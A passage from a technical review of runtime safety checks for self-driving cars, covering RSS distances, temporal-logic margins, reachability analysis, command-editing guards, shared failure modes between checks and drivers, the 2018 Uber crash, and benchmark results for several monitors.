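The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than c. If c is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car can start 43 metres behind, follow every rule, and still hit it at about 6 m/s. A larger c would prevent this but would also make the rear car follow at a greater distance. If c were infinite, the car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, since the choice determines what every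 driver may assume about the others.

### Rules with a margin

RSS rules apply from moment to moment, but many traffic rules concern a stretch of time, such as stopping at a sign before entering a junction. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. "Always" (written G) means that a condition holds throughout a time window, and "eventually" (written F) means that it holds at least once. For example, a rule that the car must stay at least 5 metres from a van for the next two seconds is:

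G[0, 2] (gap ≥ 5)

A program can calculate whether a planned path obeys the rule and by how much. For "always", this margin is the smallest value of gap − 5 in the window. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, 24 metres behind a stationary van. One plan brakes at 4 m/s² immediately, and the other brakes at the same rate half a second later.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Margin |
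|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, brakes now (metres) | 24 | 18.5 | 14 | 10.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Gap, brakes later (metres) | 24 | 18 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The first plan obeys the rule with 3 metres to spare, and the second breaks it by half a metre. A planner can use these numbers to rank candidate paths or to detect paths that only narrowly obey the rule.

For "eventually", the margin is the largest value in the window, because the condition only has to hold once. The rule F[0, 2] (speed ≤ 5) has a margin of 1 m/s for the first plan, which slows to 4 m/s by the end. If the car must obey both rules, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. Engineers have to put metres and metres per second on a common scale before comparing them, and their choice of scale affects which rule appears closer to failing.

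The margin applies to one predicted future. If the van rolls backwards or the car drifts from its plan, the true margin will be different. The calculated margin also covers only the chosen window, so a plan can satisfy a rule checked over two seconds and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash in the third.

### A stopping path in reserve

Reachability analysis calculates the set of all positions the car could occupy over the next few seconds under given assumptions, and a similar set for each other road user. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) counts a small autonomous racing car as safe for that period if the car's set never touches the track boundary, an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

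Exact sets take too long to compute, so the program uses simpler shapes that are certain to contain them. It may reject a safe plan because the larger shapes overlap, but it will not approve an unsafe one as long as its assumptions hold. The algorithm in that paper refines the shapes in repeated passes to reduce false alarms, but the answer has to arrive before the next control decision. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) puts the time available at 10 to 100 milliseconds.

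Checking a few seconds ahead does not ensure that the car will have a safe option afterwards. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) solves this by requiring every plan to end in a safe state. Each plan is a short stretch of the car's intended driving, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. If the whole plan passes the check, the car drives the first part. If no new plan passes in the next cycle, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it has already verified.

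Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian at the kerb 30 metres ahead, and the check allows for the pedestrian stepping into the lane at any moment. The car replans every 0.1 seconds, covering 1 metre between plans, and its reserve manoeuvre is to brake at 4 m/s², which takes 12.5 metres. A new plan therefore passes only if the pedestrian is at least 13.5 metres away. At 14 metres, the plan to continue for one more cycle passes, but the next plan, at 13 metres, fails, so the car brakes and stops half a metre short of the pedestrian.

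If the plan allowed for harder braking, the car could keep its speed for longer. At 8 m/s² it would need only 7.25 metres to stop, but any stop would be much harsher. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort during the manoeuvre and the chance of needing it.

The example also shows why the assumptions about other people cannot be too pessimistic. A car that had to stop for everyone standing at a kerb could hardly cross a town. The check therefore has to assume that some pedestrians will stay where they are, and its guarantee holds only if they do. Setting the front car's braking limit in RSS involves the same choice.

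*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis to a learned decision-maker. A language model proposes a series of driving actions, and the program tests each in turn until it finds one the car can carry out while obeying the traffic rules. In parallel, the program computes a fail-safe manoeuvre. This manoeuvre can end by handing control to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved safe, rather than by stopping the car, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

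### A guard that edits the command

The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues edits the final command and does not help choose a route or path. At each time step, it reads the scene and calculates a limit for each of five rules.

The guard represents throttle and brake as a single number u, throttle minus brake, which runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). A second number gives the steering. Four rules set an upper limit on u, and the fifth limits steering. The guard uses data from radar and from TransFuser v6's own object list, overhead map and planned waypoints.

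The central rule prevents the car from driving into something on its planned path. The guard draws a corridor around the waypoints and ignores anything outside it, so parked cars at the kerb do not trigger braking on a bend. When the waypoints steer round an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor so that the car can pass. Inside the corridor, the guard detects obstacles in two ways. One takes objects that the model has recognised and adds their speeds from radar. The other responds to anything solid on radar, whether or not the model has recognised it. The guard uses the more cautious result, and it continues to treat a confirmed obstacle as present for a short time if the sensors lose it.

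For an obstacle moving in the same direction, the required gap is close to the one in RSS, but without the allowance for accelerating during the response time. In the earlier example, it is 50 − 25 + 10 = 35 metres, compared with 43 under RSS. The shorter gap is reasonable if the guard cuts the throttle promptly, which it does whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

The other rules for u compare the car's speed with the highest safe one. If the car has room d and can brake at rate b, that speed is √(2bd). The limit on u is:

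(safe speed − current speed) / scaling speed

The guard limits the result to between −1 and 1. The scaling speed determines how sharply the guard reacts. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no value for this speed, so this example uses 5 m/s.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s on an otherwise clear road with a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). It has 12 metres of room, and its brakes can deliver 6 m/s². The safe speed is √(2 × 6 × 12), or 12 m/s, so the throttle limit is (12 − 15) / 5, or −0.6. The learned driver has proposed a throttle of 0.4, which exceeds this limit.

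| Rule | What it compares | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision on planned path | Gap to an obstacle in the corridor and the gap needed | None |
| Speed limit | Current speed and the urban limit | u ≤ −0.22 |
| Red light | Current speed and the safe speed for the stop line | u ≤ −0.6 |
| Pedestrian | Closing speed and the safe speed for the crossing | None |
| Steering | Steering and the most the tyres can take at this speed | Not exceeded |

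The guard then finds the allowed command closest to the proposed one in straight-line distance. Because each rule limits only one of the two numbers, the guard does this by cutting each number back to its tightest limit. Here u falls from 0.4 to −0.6, which means no throttle and a brake setting of 0.6, and the steering stays the same. At 10 m/s the red-light limit would have been exactly 0.4, so the guard would not have changed the command.

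The steering rule uses a simple model of how a car turns, in which sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. If the tyres can safely take 4 m/s² and the axles are 2.9 metres apart, the front wheels may turn by up to about 6.6 degrees at 10 m/s but only 1.7 degrees at 20 m/s. The rule also sets a minimum allowance so that the car can always steer a little.

Every correction has a traceable cause, and the same scene always produces the same correction. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also call the corrections safe by construction, provided that perception is right, but the worked example does not support this. The car needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 m/s at 6 m/s², so it will overrun its 12 metres of room whatever the guard does, yet the guard commands only 60% of full braking.

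Intervening earlier does not fully solve the problem. At 12 m/s with 12 metres of room, the car is at its safe speed and the limit is zero, so the guard cuts the throttle but does not brake. As the room shrinks, the safe speed drops and gentle braking begins. If full braking delivers 8 m/s² and the brakes respond in proportion to the command, then with a scaling speed of 5 m/s the car would still be moving at about 7 m/s at the end of the 12 metres. The safe speed is zero beyond that point, so the braking would ease off once the car slowed below 5 m/s, and the car would overrun by about 4.5 metres. With a scaling speed of 1 m/s, it would overrun by about 0.3 metres.

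The guard measures the available distance to a point short of the hazard, so a large enough buffer would absorb the overrun. Its collision rule also has an emergency limit at close range. But engineers have to tune and test both the buffer and the emergency limit, whereas the RSS distance follows from a proof. The red-light rule weakens further when the model's confidence in the light's colour is low, because the guard then applies a softer limit. In simulation, the guard still raised TransFuser v6's success rate on unfamiliar routes from 70.7% to 81.3%.

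### What the guarantees assume

| Check | What it establishes | Other road users | The car | A safe way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | The car will not hit the one ahead | Brake within the assumed limit and do not reverse | Responds and brakes as assumed | The car starts from a safe gap |
| Temporal-logic margin | The predicted path obeys the rule in the window | Move as predicted | Follows the path | The check supplies none |
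| Reachability with a reserve path | The car can always reach a safe state | Stay within their predicted sets | Follows the reserve path, and the check finishes in time | The car starts with a verified path |
| Guard | The command is within every limit | Brake no harder than assumed | Brakes as assumed | Slowing or stopping is enough |

Engineers can measure how well a car brakes, but the result depends on the road. If wet tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² in the RSS example, while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance grows from 43 to 62 metres. If the rear car's system does not detect that its tyres are wet, the car will follow too closely even though it complies with its rule.

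The guard needs a safe way out even though its calculation always has an answer. No limit can fall below −1, so full braking is always allowed, but if the learned driver has already steered into the oncoming lane, the answer may be to stop there. The reserve-path method avoids this by letting the car enter only positions with a verified exit, but it has to check whole paths and not just the next command.

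All four checks also assume correct perception. If the true gap is 40 metres and the car estimates it at 50, the RSS rule can approve a following distance that it should reject, even though the proof is still valid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately, proposing that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object, so that a crash requires both to fail at once.

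Errors in predicting what other road users will do also undermine explicit rules. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied Koopman and Wagner's monitor idea to two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. A simple monitor checked whether the planned path overlapped with where the planner predicted other road users would go. These predictions were often wrong, which made the rule unreliable.

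A small network trained to spot dangerous plans from the planner's internal features did better. It caught half of the collisions on nuScenes, although more than half of its warnings there were false. In simulated emergencies, braking hard at its warnings reduced collisions by about two thirds. But nobody can verify such a network the way they can verify a stopping rule, and its warnings depend on features computed by the same planner it is supposed to check.

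## The case that checks fail together with the system they check

A runtime check cannot correct an error that it shares with the driving system. Even a verified stopping rule does not help if it relies on the same perception system that missed the pedestrian.

Many people who raise this objection also favour checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding learned components with simpler, conventionally engineered ones, but warn that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". In their account, a check relies both on general facts, such as how quickly cars brake, and on knowledge of what is around the vehicle at that moment. Engineers can write down and verify the general facts. A drone that only has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can get the rest from an ordinary navigation system, so engineers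 can verify the whole check. A car in traffic has to locate other road users, and software without machine learning gives only a crude picture of them.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) makes the checker entirely responsible for safety so that the driving software can remain untrusted. In this design, if the checker cannot perceive a hazard, no trusted component protects against it.

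### Shared blind spots

Suppose a learned driving system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles. A check that misses 1% of these errors at random leaves one per million miles. But if half the errors come from hazards that neither the system nor the check detects, the check catches none of that half, and about 50 errors per million miles remain.

Suppose a driving system makes 100 errors per million miles. Let c be the share of errors whose cause also makes the check fail, and m the share of the other errors that the check misses. The check then misses 100 × (c + (1 − c)m) errors per million miles.

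| Share of errors with a shared cause | Errors left if the check misses 1% of the others | Errors left if it misses 0.1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.1 |

If a check always misses 1% of the driving system's errors because both fail together, and misses 1% of the rest, about twice as many errors go undetected as with a 1% miss rate alone. If shared failures make up 10% of errors, improving the check's performance on the rest makes little difference.

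Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. They would run all the versions and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was accepted only if it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

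Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from the University of California, Irvine, was right on 99.9% of all tests but failed on all 323 of those inputs, so as a check on the Virginia program it would have been wrong every time it was needed.

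Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong. Learned systems may have more in common than these programmers did, since networks trained on similar recordings can pick up the same shortcuts and brittle features.

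The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

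Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They note that radar and lidar software can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at the same time. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. There is little evidence on such combinations. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier studies had considered compound sensor faults only marginally.

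### Alarms that are mostly false

Suppose a check raises one true alarm per 10,000 miles and one false alarm per 100 miles. About 99% of its alarms are then false, but the check can still be very accurate per decision. At 30 mph and ten decisions a second, a car makes 120,000 decisions in 100 miles, and the check raises a false alarm on only one of them. For even half the alarms to be true, the check would have to cut its false alarms to one in 12 million decisions.

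A needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous, and Werling and colleagues write separate safety requirements against unnecessary braking. Designers therefore have good reason to loosen a check. If loosening it raised the miss rate from 1% to 20%, uncaught errors in the earlier example would rise from one to 20 per million miles, even if the check and the driving system shared no blind spots.

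In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot simultaneously be simple enough to verify, avoid needless interventions and prevent crashes in a wide range of conditions. Their example is a lidar check in snow. A simple monitor cannot tell snowflakes from obstacles, so it might count how many laser points show something close to the car. If it brakes only when there are many close points, it may miss a motorcycle, which produces only a few. If a few are enough to make it brake, it will brake for snow on an empty road. Filtering out the snow would help with both problems, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

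Adding more checks still involves a trade-off between safety and availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three kinds of monitor on a vision system for landing aircraft. The combined safety gain nearly matched the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the monitors mostly caught different errors. But each added monitor made the system unavailable more often.

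Pressure to loosen checks was a factor in the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software kept changing its classification of her and never established where she was heading.

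Uber's self-driving system determined that a collision with Elaine Herzberg was unavoidable only about a second before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, a feature called "action suppression" then held back braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. At 39 mph, the car covers about 17 metres in that time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which might have served as a separate check, because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

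The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The case is good evidence of why designers loosen checks, but it cannot show how often loosening them leads to deaths.

### Scenes the rules leave out

Sometimes the right action breaks a written rule. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid line, a sensible driver waits for a gap and crosses the line, while a check that enforces the line keeps the car where it is. At a red light, a driver may need to edge past the stop line to let an ambulance through. Engineers can add exceptions, but these have exceptions of their own. For instance, an officer's wave may override a red light, but not if the officer is waving at the next lane.

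In other scenes, no rule covers the hazard. Werling and colleagues use potholes to illustrate this gap in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics. The standard starts from the car's intended behaviour, so if nobody has specified that the car should slow down for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the process produces no safeguard against it. The five rules in the guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues would not slow the car for a pothole either.

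Engineers leave some hazards out of the requirements on purpose. In an illustrative calculation, Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours of driving. They accept that risk without writing a requirement for it.

A rule against collisions also doesn't cover other harms. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents reported by the City of San Francisco in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. They also doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi. People who write rules, like people who collect training data, cannot list events that nobody has thought of.

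Bloomfield and Rushby also give a counterargument. Many circumstances can lead to a crash, but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, chiefly braking and swerving. A check that detects an imminent collision therefore does not need to identify the cause.

### Separate sensors and simpler questions

BMW designed its system to address both shared blind spots and false alarms. In a simplified version that Werling and colleagues describe, radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel, with a neural network trained on its own dataset. Each channel checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it. A single channel therefore can't trigger the brakes with a false alarm or prevent braking by missing a hazard.

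They illustrate the benefit with 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which one of the three sensors never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters.

If some shared cause makes two of the sensors miss a pedestrian together once in 10,000 encounters, the combined failure rate rises about tenfold. Yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would include no such case. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that using different sensor types reduces shared causes of failure but does not eliminate them, so their full method models the dependence explicitly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy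 by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. A second camera, for example, helps if the first breaks but may do little against fog.

A check can also have a simpler task than the driving system. The driving system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked car to predict how each will move. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could detect objects without classifying them and keep a cautious margin around each. In the Tempe crash, the changing labels ("vehicle", "bicycle", "other", "unknown") would have mattered much less to a check that only detected whether something was in the way.

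Such a check also brakes for harmless objects, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer between the driver and the emergency brake. If the driver takes an object for a cardboard box and plans to run over it, the middle layer treats it as an unknown obstruction and changes lanes early, so the emergency brake isn't needed. They compare this to nuclear power stations, where a limiting system intervenes before an emergency shutdown is needed. The middle layer may use machine learning because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare, while the final safety claim depends on the simpler emergency brake.

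Chow and colleagues propose that the learned driving system should give the monitor evidence that the road is clear. In snow, the driving system selects lidar points whose laser beams passed between the flakes and reached beyond the car's stopping distance. The monitor then checks that these points cover the lane densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor digitally signs each point, so the driving system cannot invent one. If the driving system overlooks a van, it will have difficulty finding points from behind the van, which blocks the laser. The monitor therefore no longer depends on the driving system's perception, but it still depends on the sensors. The researchers tested the idea on a tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow.

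### Ranking the rules

Engineers can handle conflicts between rules by ranking them. The check compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. For the broken-down lorry, the first rule might be to avoid collisions, the second to avoid staying blocked for more than a minute, and the third to stay behind the solid line. The car would wait for a minute and then cross the line when the other lane was clear.

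The same ranking would also send the car past a long queue at a junction, because the queue blocks the lane for more than a minute. To prevent this, the check has to distinguish a broken-down lorry from a line of waiting cars, which again depends on perception. Ranking also cannot help with a pothole if no rule covers road surfaces.

### What depends on measured rates

Parts of the doubters' case follow from logic alone. If a check relies only on a scene estimate that omits a pedestrian, it cannot brake for that pedestrian. A list of rules cannot forbid a harm that none of them covers. If a check relies on a single threshold, loosening that threshold to avoid false alarms can never reduce misses.

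How much these limits matter depends on failure rates, which logic alone can't establish. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) shows how much the answer can depend on the rates assumed. In some of its simulations, the driving policy failed once in 1,000 times when perception had failed, and once in a million times when perception was correct. Joint failures still mattered less than the policy's failures on correctly detected hazards, given the paper's assumption that perception rarely failed. With those two policy failure rates, joint failures would matter more if perception failed on more than about one hazard in 1,000.

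A large blind spot shared by the driver and the check is fairly easy to find. If 50 errors per million miles get past both, 100,000 test miles should contain about five, provided testers can recognise them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million takes about three million miles with no such errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at the far lower rates that life-critical systems require. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but think testing can support modest confidence in independence, which may be enough for a layer that only has to make emergency stops rare.

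*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a monitor can become out of date as its sensors degrade or its surroundings change, so even a well-measured rate may not last. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that, in radio networks, a rate also doesn't limit what an attacker can do to a monitor's inputs.

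## Whether rule checks prevent crashes in unfamiliar scenes

In a simulated test on unfamiliar routes, five hand-written rules roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects for TransFuser v6, a learned driver. The rules come from a guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues that cuts back any throttle, brake or steering command that exceeds a limit. Researchers have tested other kinds of check mostly with weaker drivers, in familiar scenes or on recordings.

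### The guard on matched routes

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded driver three times on each of Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes, without retraining it.

| | Standard routes, no guard | Standard routes, guard | Changed routes, no guard | Changed routes, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

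On the changed routes, the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points. (The paper reports this as 15%, the increase relative to 70.7%.) The gap in success between standard and changed routes shrank from 22.6 points to 11. Better training had mostly raised scores on both kinds of route without closing that gap. BridgeDrive, the best model driving alone, succeeded on only 75% of the changed routes.

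Without the guard, the car hit a pedestrian on 6.3% of routes, a fixed object on 15.0% and another vehicle on 4.7%. With it, those shares were 3.0%, 7.7% and 3.3%. If these are shares of 300 runs, the counts fell from 19 to 9 for pedestrians, 45 to 23 for fixed objects, and 14 to 10 for vehicles. A difference of four runs could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the guard prevents collisions with other vehicles.

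Fewer collisions may not explain the whole gain in success rate. The three collision rates fell by 12 points in total, but timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. Unless many runs failed in more than one way, these changes account for a gain of only 4 to 7 points, and the rest must come from something else, such as fewer red-light infractions.

Part of the improvement could also come from how the comparison was made. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded driver themselves and took the unguarded results from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard. They used the same model weights and attribute every difference to the guard, but results in CARLA vary from run to run, and running the unguarded driver on the same machines would have been a better control. Still, random variation alone probably doesn't explain 32 more successes in 300 runs.

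### What the guard costs

The guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it cannot find another route, so its interventions delay the car. The share of routes with infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. These infractions evidently do not count as failures, since the car succeeded on 81.3% of the routes. The driving score barely changed because the guard turned many crashes into stalled routes, and a car that crashes late in a route still gets partial credit.

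On standard routes, the guard reduced the number of successful runs only slightly, from 280 to 277. The drop was larger on Bench2Drive, where the guard lowered TransFuser v6's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8% and so raised its failure rate about fivefold.

The guard raises the success rate by 10.6 points on unfamiliar hazards but lowers it on familiar ones, so its overall effect depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar hazards. If the loss on familiar hazards is one point, as on Fail2Drive's standard routes, the guard raises the overall success rate only when more than about 9% of hazards are unfamiliar. If the loss is 4.2 points, as on Bench2Drive, the threshold is about 28%. This calculation counts a stalled car as just as bad as a crashed one. Anyone who thinks a crash is much worse would accept the guard even if unfamiliar hazards were far rarer.

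### The painted wall and the oncoming lane

The four strongest learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined, including one with lidar, all failed when faced with Fail2Drive's walls. In an example from the guard's trial, TransFuser v6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like an open road, and the guard braked.

The learned model's list of objects did not help the guard at the painted wall. However, the guard also brakes for anything solid that radar detects on the planned path, and radar can detect a wall despite the paint. TransFuser v6 receives radar data too but had not learned to brake in this situation, so the guard compensated for the driver's failure without needing an extra sensor.

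This is only one example, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no separate scores for the wall scenes. Real radar may be harder to use, since Werling and colleagues note that radar software has difficulty telling stationary objects from the background. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say they did not tune the guard to Fail2Drive, but they knew the benchmark and name animals among the obstacles that the collision rule should catch, so this was not quite a test of rules written before anyone had seen the scenes.

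In another example, the planner steered into the oncoming lane. Every command that would have kept the car moving broke a rule, so the guard stopped the car and the run timed out. The guard could not bring the car back to its lane because it only edits commands and has no path of its own to follow. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the extra timeouts to cases like this.

### Mistakes that simple planners avoid

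The wall is an extreme case, but learned planners also make serious mistakes in ordinary traffic. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) argue that even the best of them fail in situations that simple rule-based planners handle easily. They examined DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, where a planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or clearly drives the wrong way. DiffusionDrive's average score was strong, at 88.1 out of 100, but it scored zero on 653 of 12,146 scenes (5.4%).

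Sural and Rajkumar did not report how a rule-based planner did on those 653 scenes, so they have not measured the difference. The closest comparison is on Fail2Drive, where the rule-based program and the learned planner PlanT 2.0 both received true object positions. The gap between them was wide, but the program's rules had been extended for the new scenes.

DriveSafer adds penalties during training for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. It also adds a check while the car drives, which scores slight variations of DiffusionDrive's preferred path and DiffusionDrive's second and third choices, using a map and the predicted positions of other road users. The car follows the safest path.

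These changes reduced the number of zero scores from 653 to 340. Zero scores for leaving the road fell from 448 to 154, while all others fell only from 205 to 186. Almost all the improvement therefore came from keeping the car on the road, which the software can check against a map if it can locate the car to within a lane. DriveSafer helped much less with avoiding other road users, which also depends on predicting their movements. Sural and Rajkumar did not test the training and the runtime check separately, so the check's own contribution is unknown.

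### A second driver in reserve

A check can also hand control to a different driver. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) describes a system that monitors a learned driver's planned path and temporarily replaces the driver with a rule-based one when the path looks dangerous.

Argus predicts three seconds ahead. It calculates vehicles' paths from their current speed, acceleration and steering, and assumes that pedestrians will keep walking in the same direction. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the predicted outlines, up to twice the original size for other vehicles. It classes a frame as dangerous if the car's outline overlaps another and the time until the predicted collision is not increasing.

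In the setting chosen for UniAD, about four in five dangerous frames trigger a takeover. The rule-based driver then sets the speed with a standard car-following formula and searches for a path around any stationary obstacle. The learned driver regains control after 20 safe frames, or one second.

The researchers tested Argus with three learned drivers on Bench2Drive's 220 routes and averaged the results over five repetitions. One version of Argus used a separate perception network to locate objects from camera images, and the other used their true positions from the simulator.

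| Driver | Success alone | Success, Argus with cameras | Success, Argus with true positions | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km, Argus with cameras | Collisions per km, Argus with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

With cameras, Argus more than doubled each driver's success rate and roughly halved the collisions. Some of the extra success came from getting stuck cars moving again, since stalls fell by about three quarters. But all three drivers were weak without Argus, and they had trained on the same kinds of scene they were tested on. The results are therefore better evidence that rules can help a poor driver than that they can help a good one in an unfamiliar scene. On 20 longer and harder routes, no driver completed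 any route, with or without Argus.

About one takeover in three was unnecessary, meaning no violation followed within three seconds. The rates of missed hazards and false alarms also depended heavily on how much Argus enlarged the outlines. On ten routes with UniAD, Argus missed a third of violations when it did not enlarge them. When it enlarged them much more than usual, more than half of its takeovers were unnecessary and the success rate fell from 60% to 20%.

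Wang and colleagues also argue that the rule-based driver can never run into a vehicle ahead if Argus has accurate information about the scene. But they set the braking rate in the driver's car-following formula at 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can reach on a dry road. The rate would have to be much lower for the guarantee to apply to a real car.

### Rule-based and learned alarms in emergencies

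Xiong and colleagues tested their rule-based monitor and their learned one, RiskMonitor, in the same emergencies. They used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds recorded street scenes and puts another road user on a collision course with the car. The other road user may be stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. UniAD drove the car, and it already adjusts its path to avoid collisions it predicts.

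The rule compared UniAD's planned path with the paths it predicted for other road users. One version of RiskMonitor used only UniAD's internal features, and the other also used the distances between the planned and predicted paths. Any alarm made the car brake to a stop and stay there. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Other road user | No alarm | Rule | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor, features and distances |
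|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| From the front | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The rule did almost as well as the better version of RiskMonitor when the other road user was stationary or came from the side. It hardly helped when the road user approached from the front, probably because UniAD's predictions showed the danger too late. RiskMonitor, which can react before the predicted paths meet, prevented many more of these collisions.

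Every NeuroNCAP run contains an emergency, so the test does not penalise false alarms, and a car that always braked would score well. Xiong and colleagues therefore also measured false alarms on ordinary nuScenes recordings, where they counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor warned of 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it warned of 71% to 84%, but no car could make emergency stops that often in traffic. With only 50 minutes of test recordings, the researchers could not measure how many dangers RiskMonitor would catch at a tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

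### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Some checks test only whether the camera image resembles the training data, without evaluating the planned path. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used large vision networks that other researchers had trained on varied images. Their best detector pairs a network that condenses each image into 768 numbers with a second model that learns which combinations of these numbers are common in the training images. The detector flags an image if its combination is rare.

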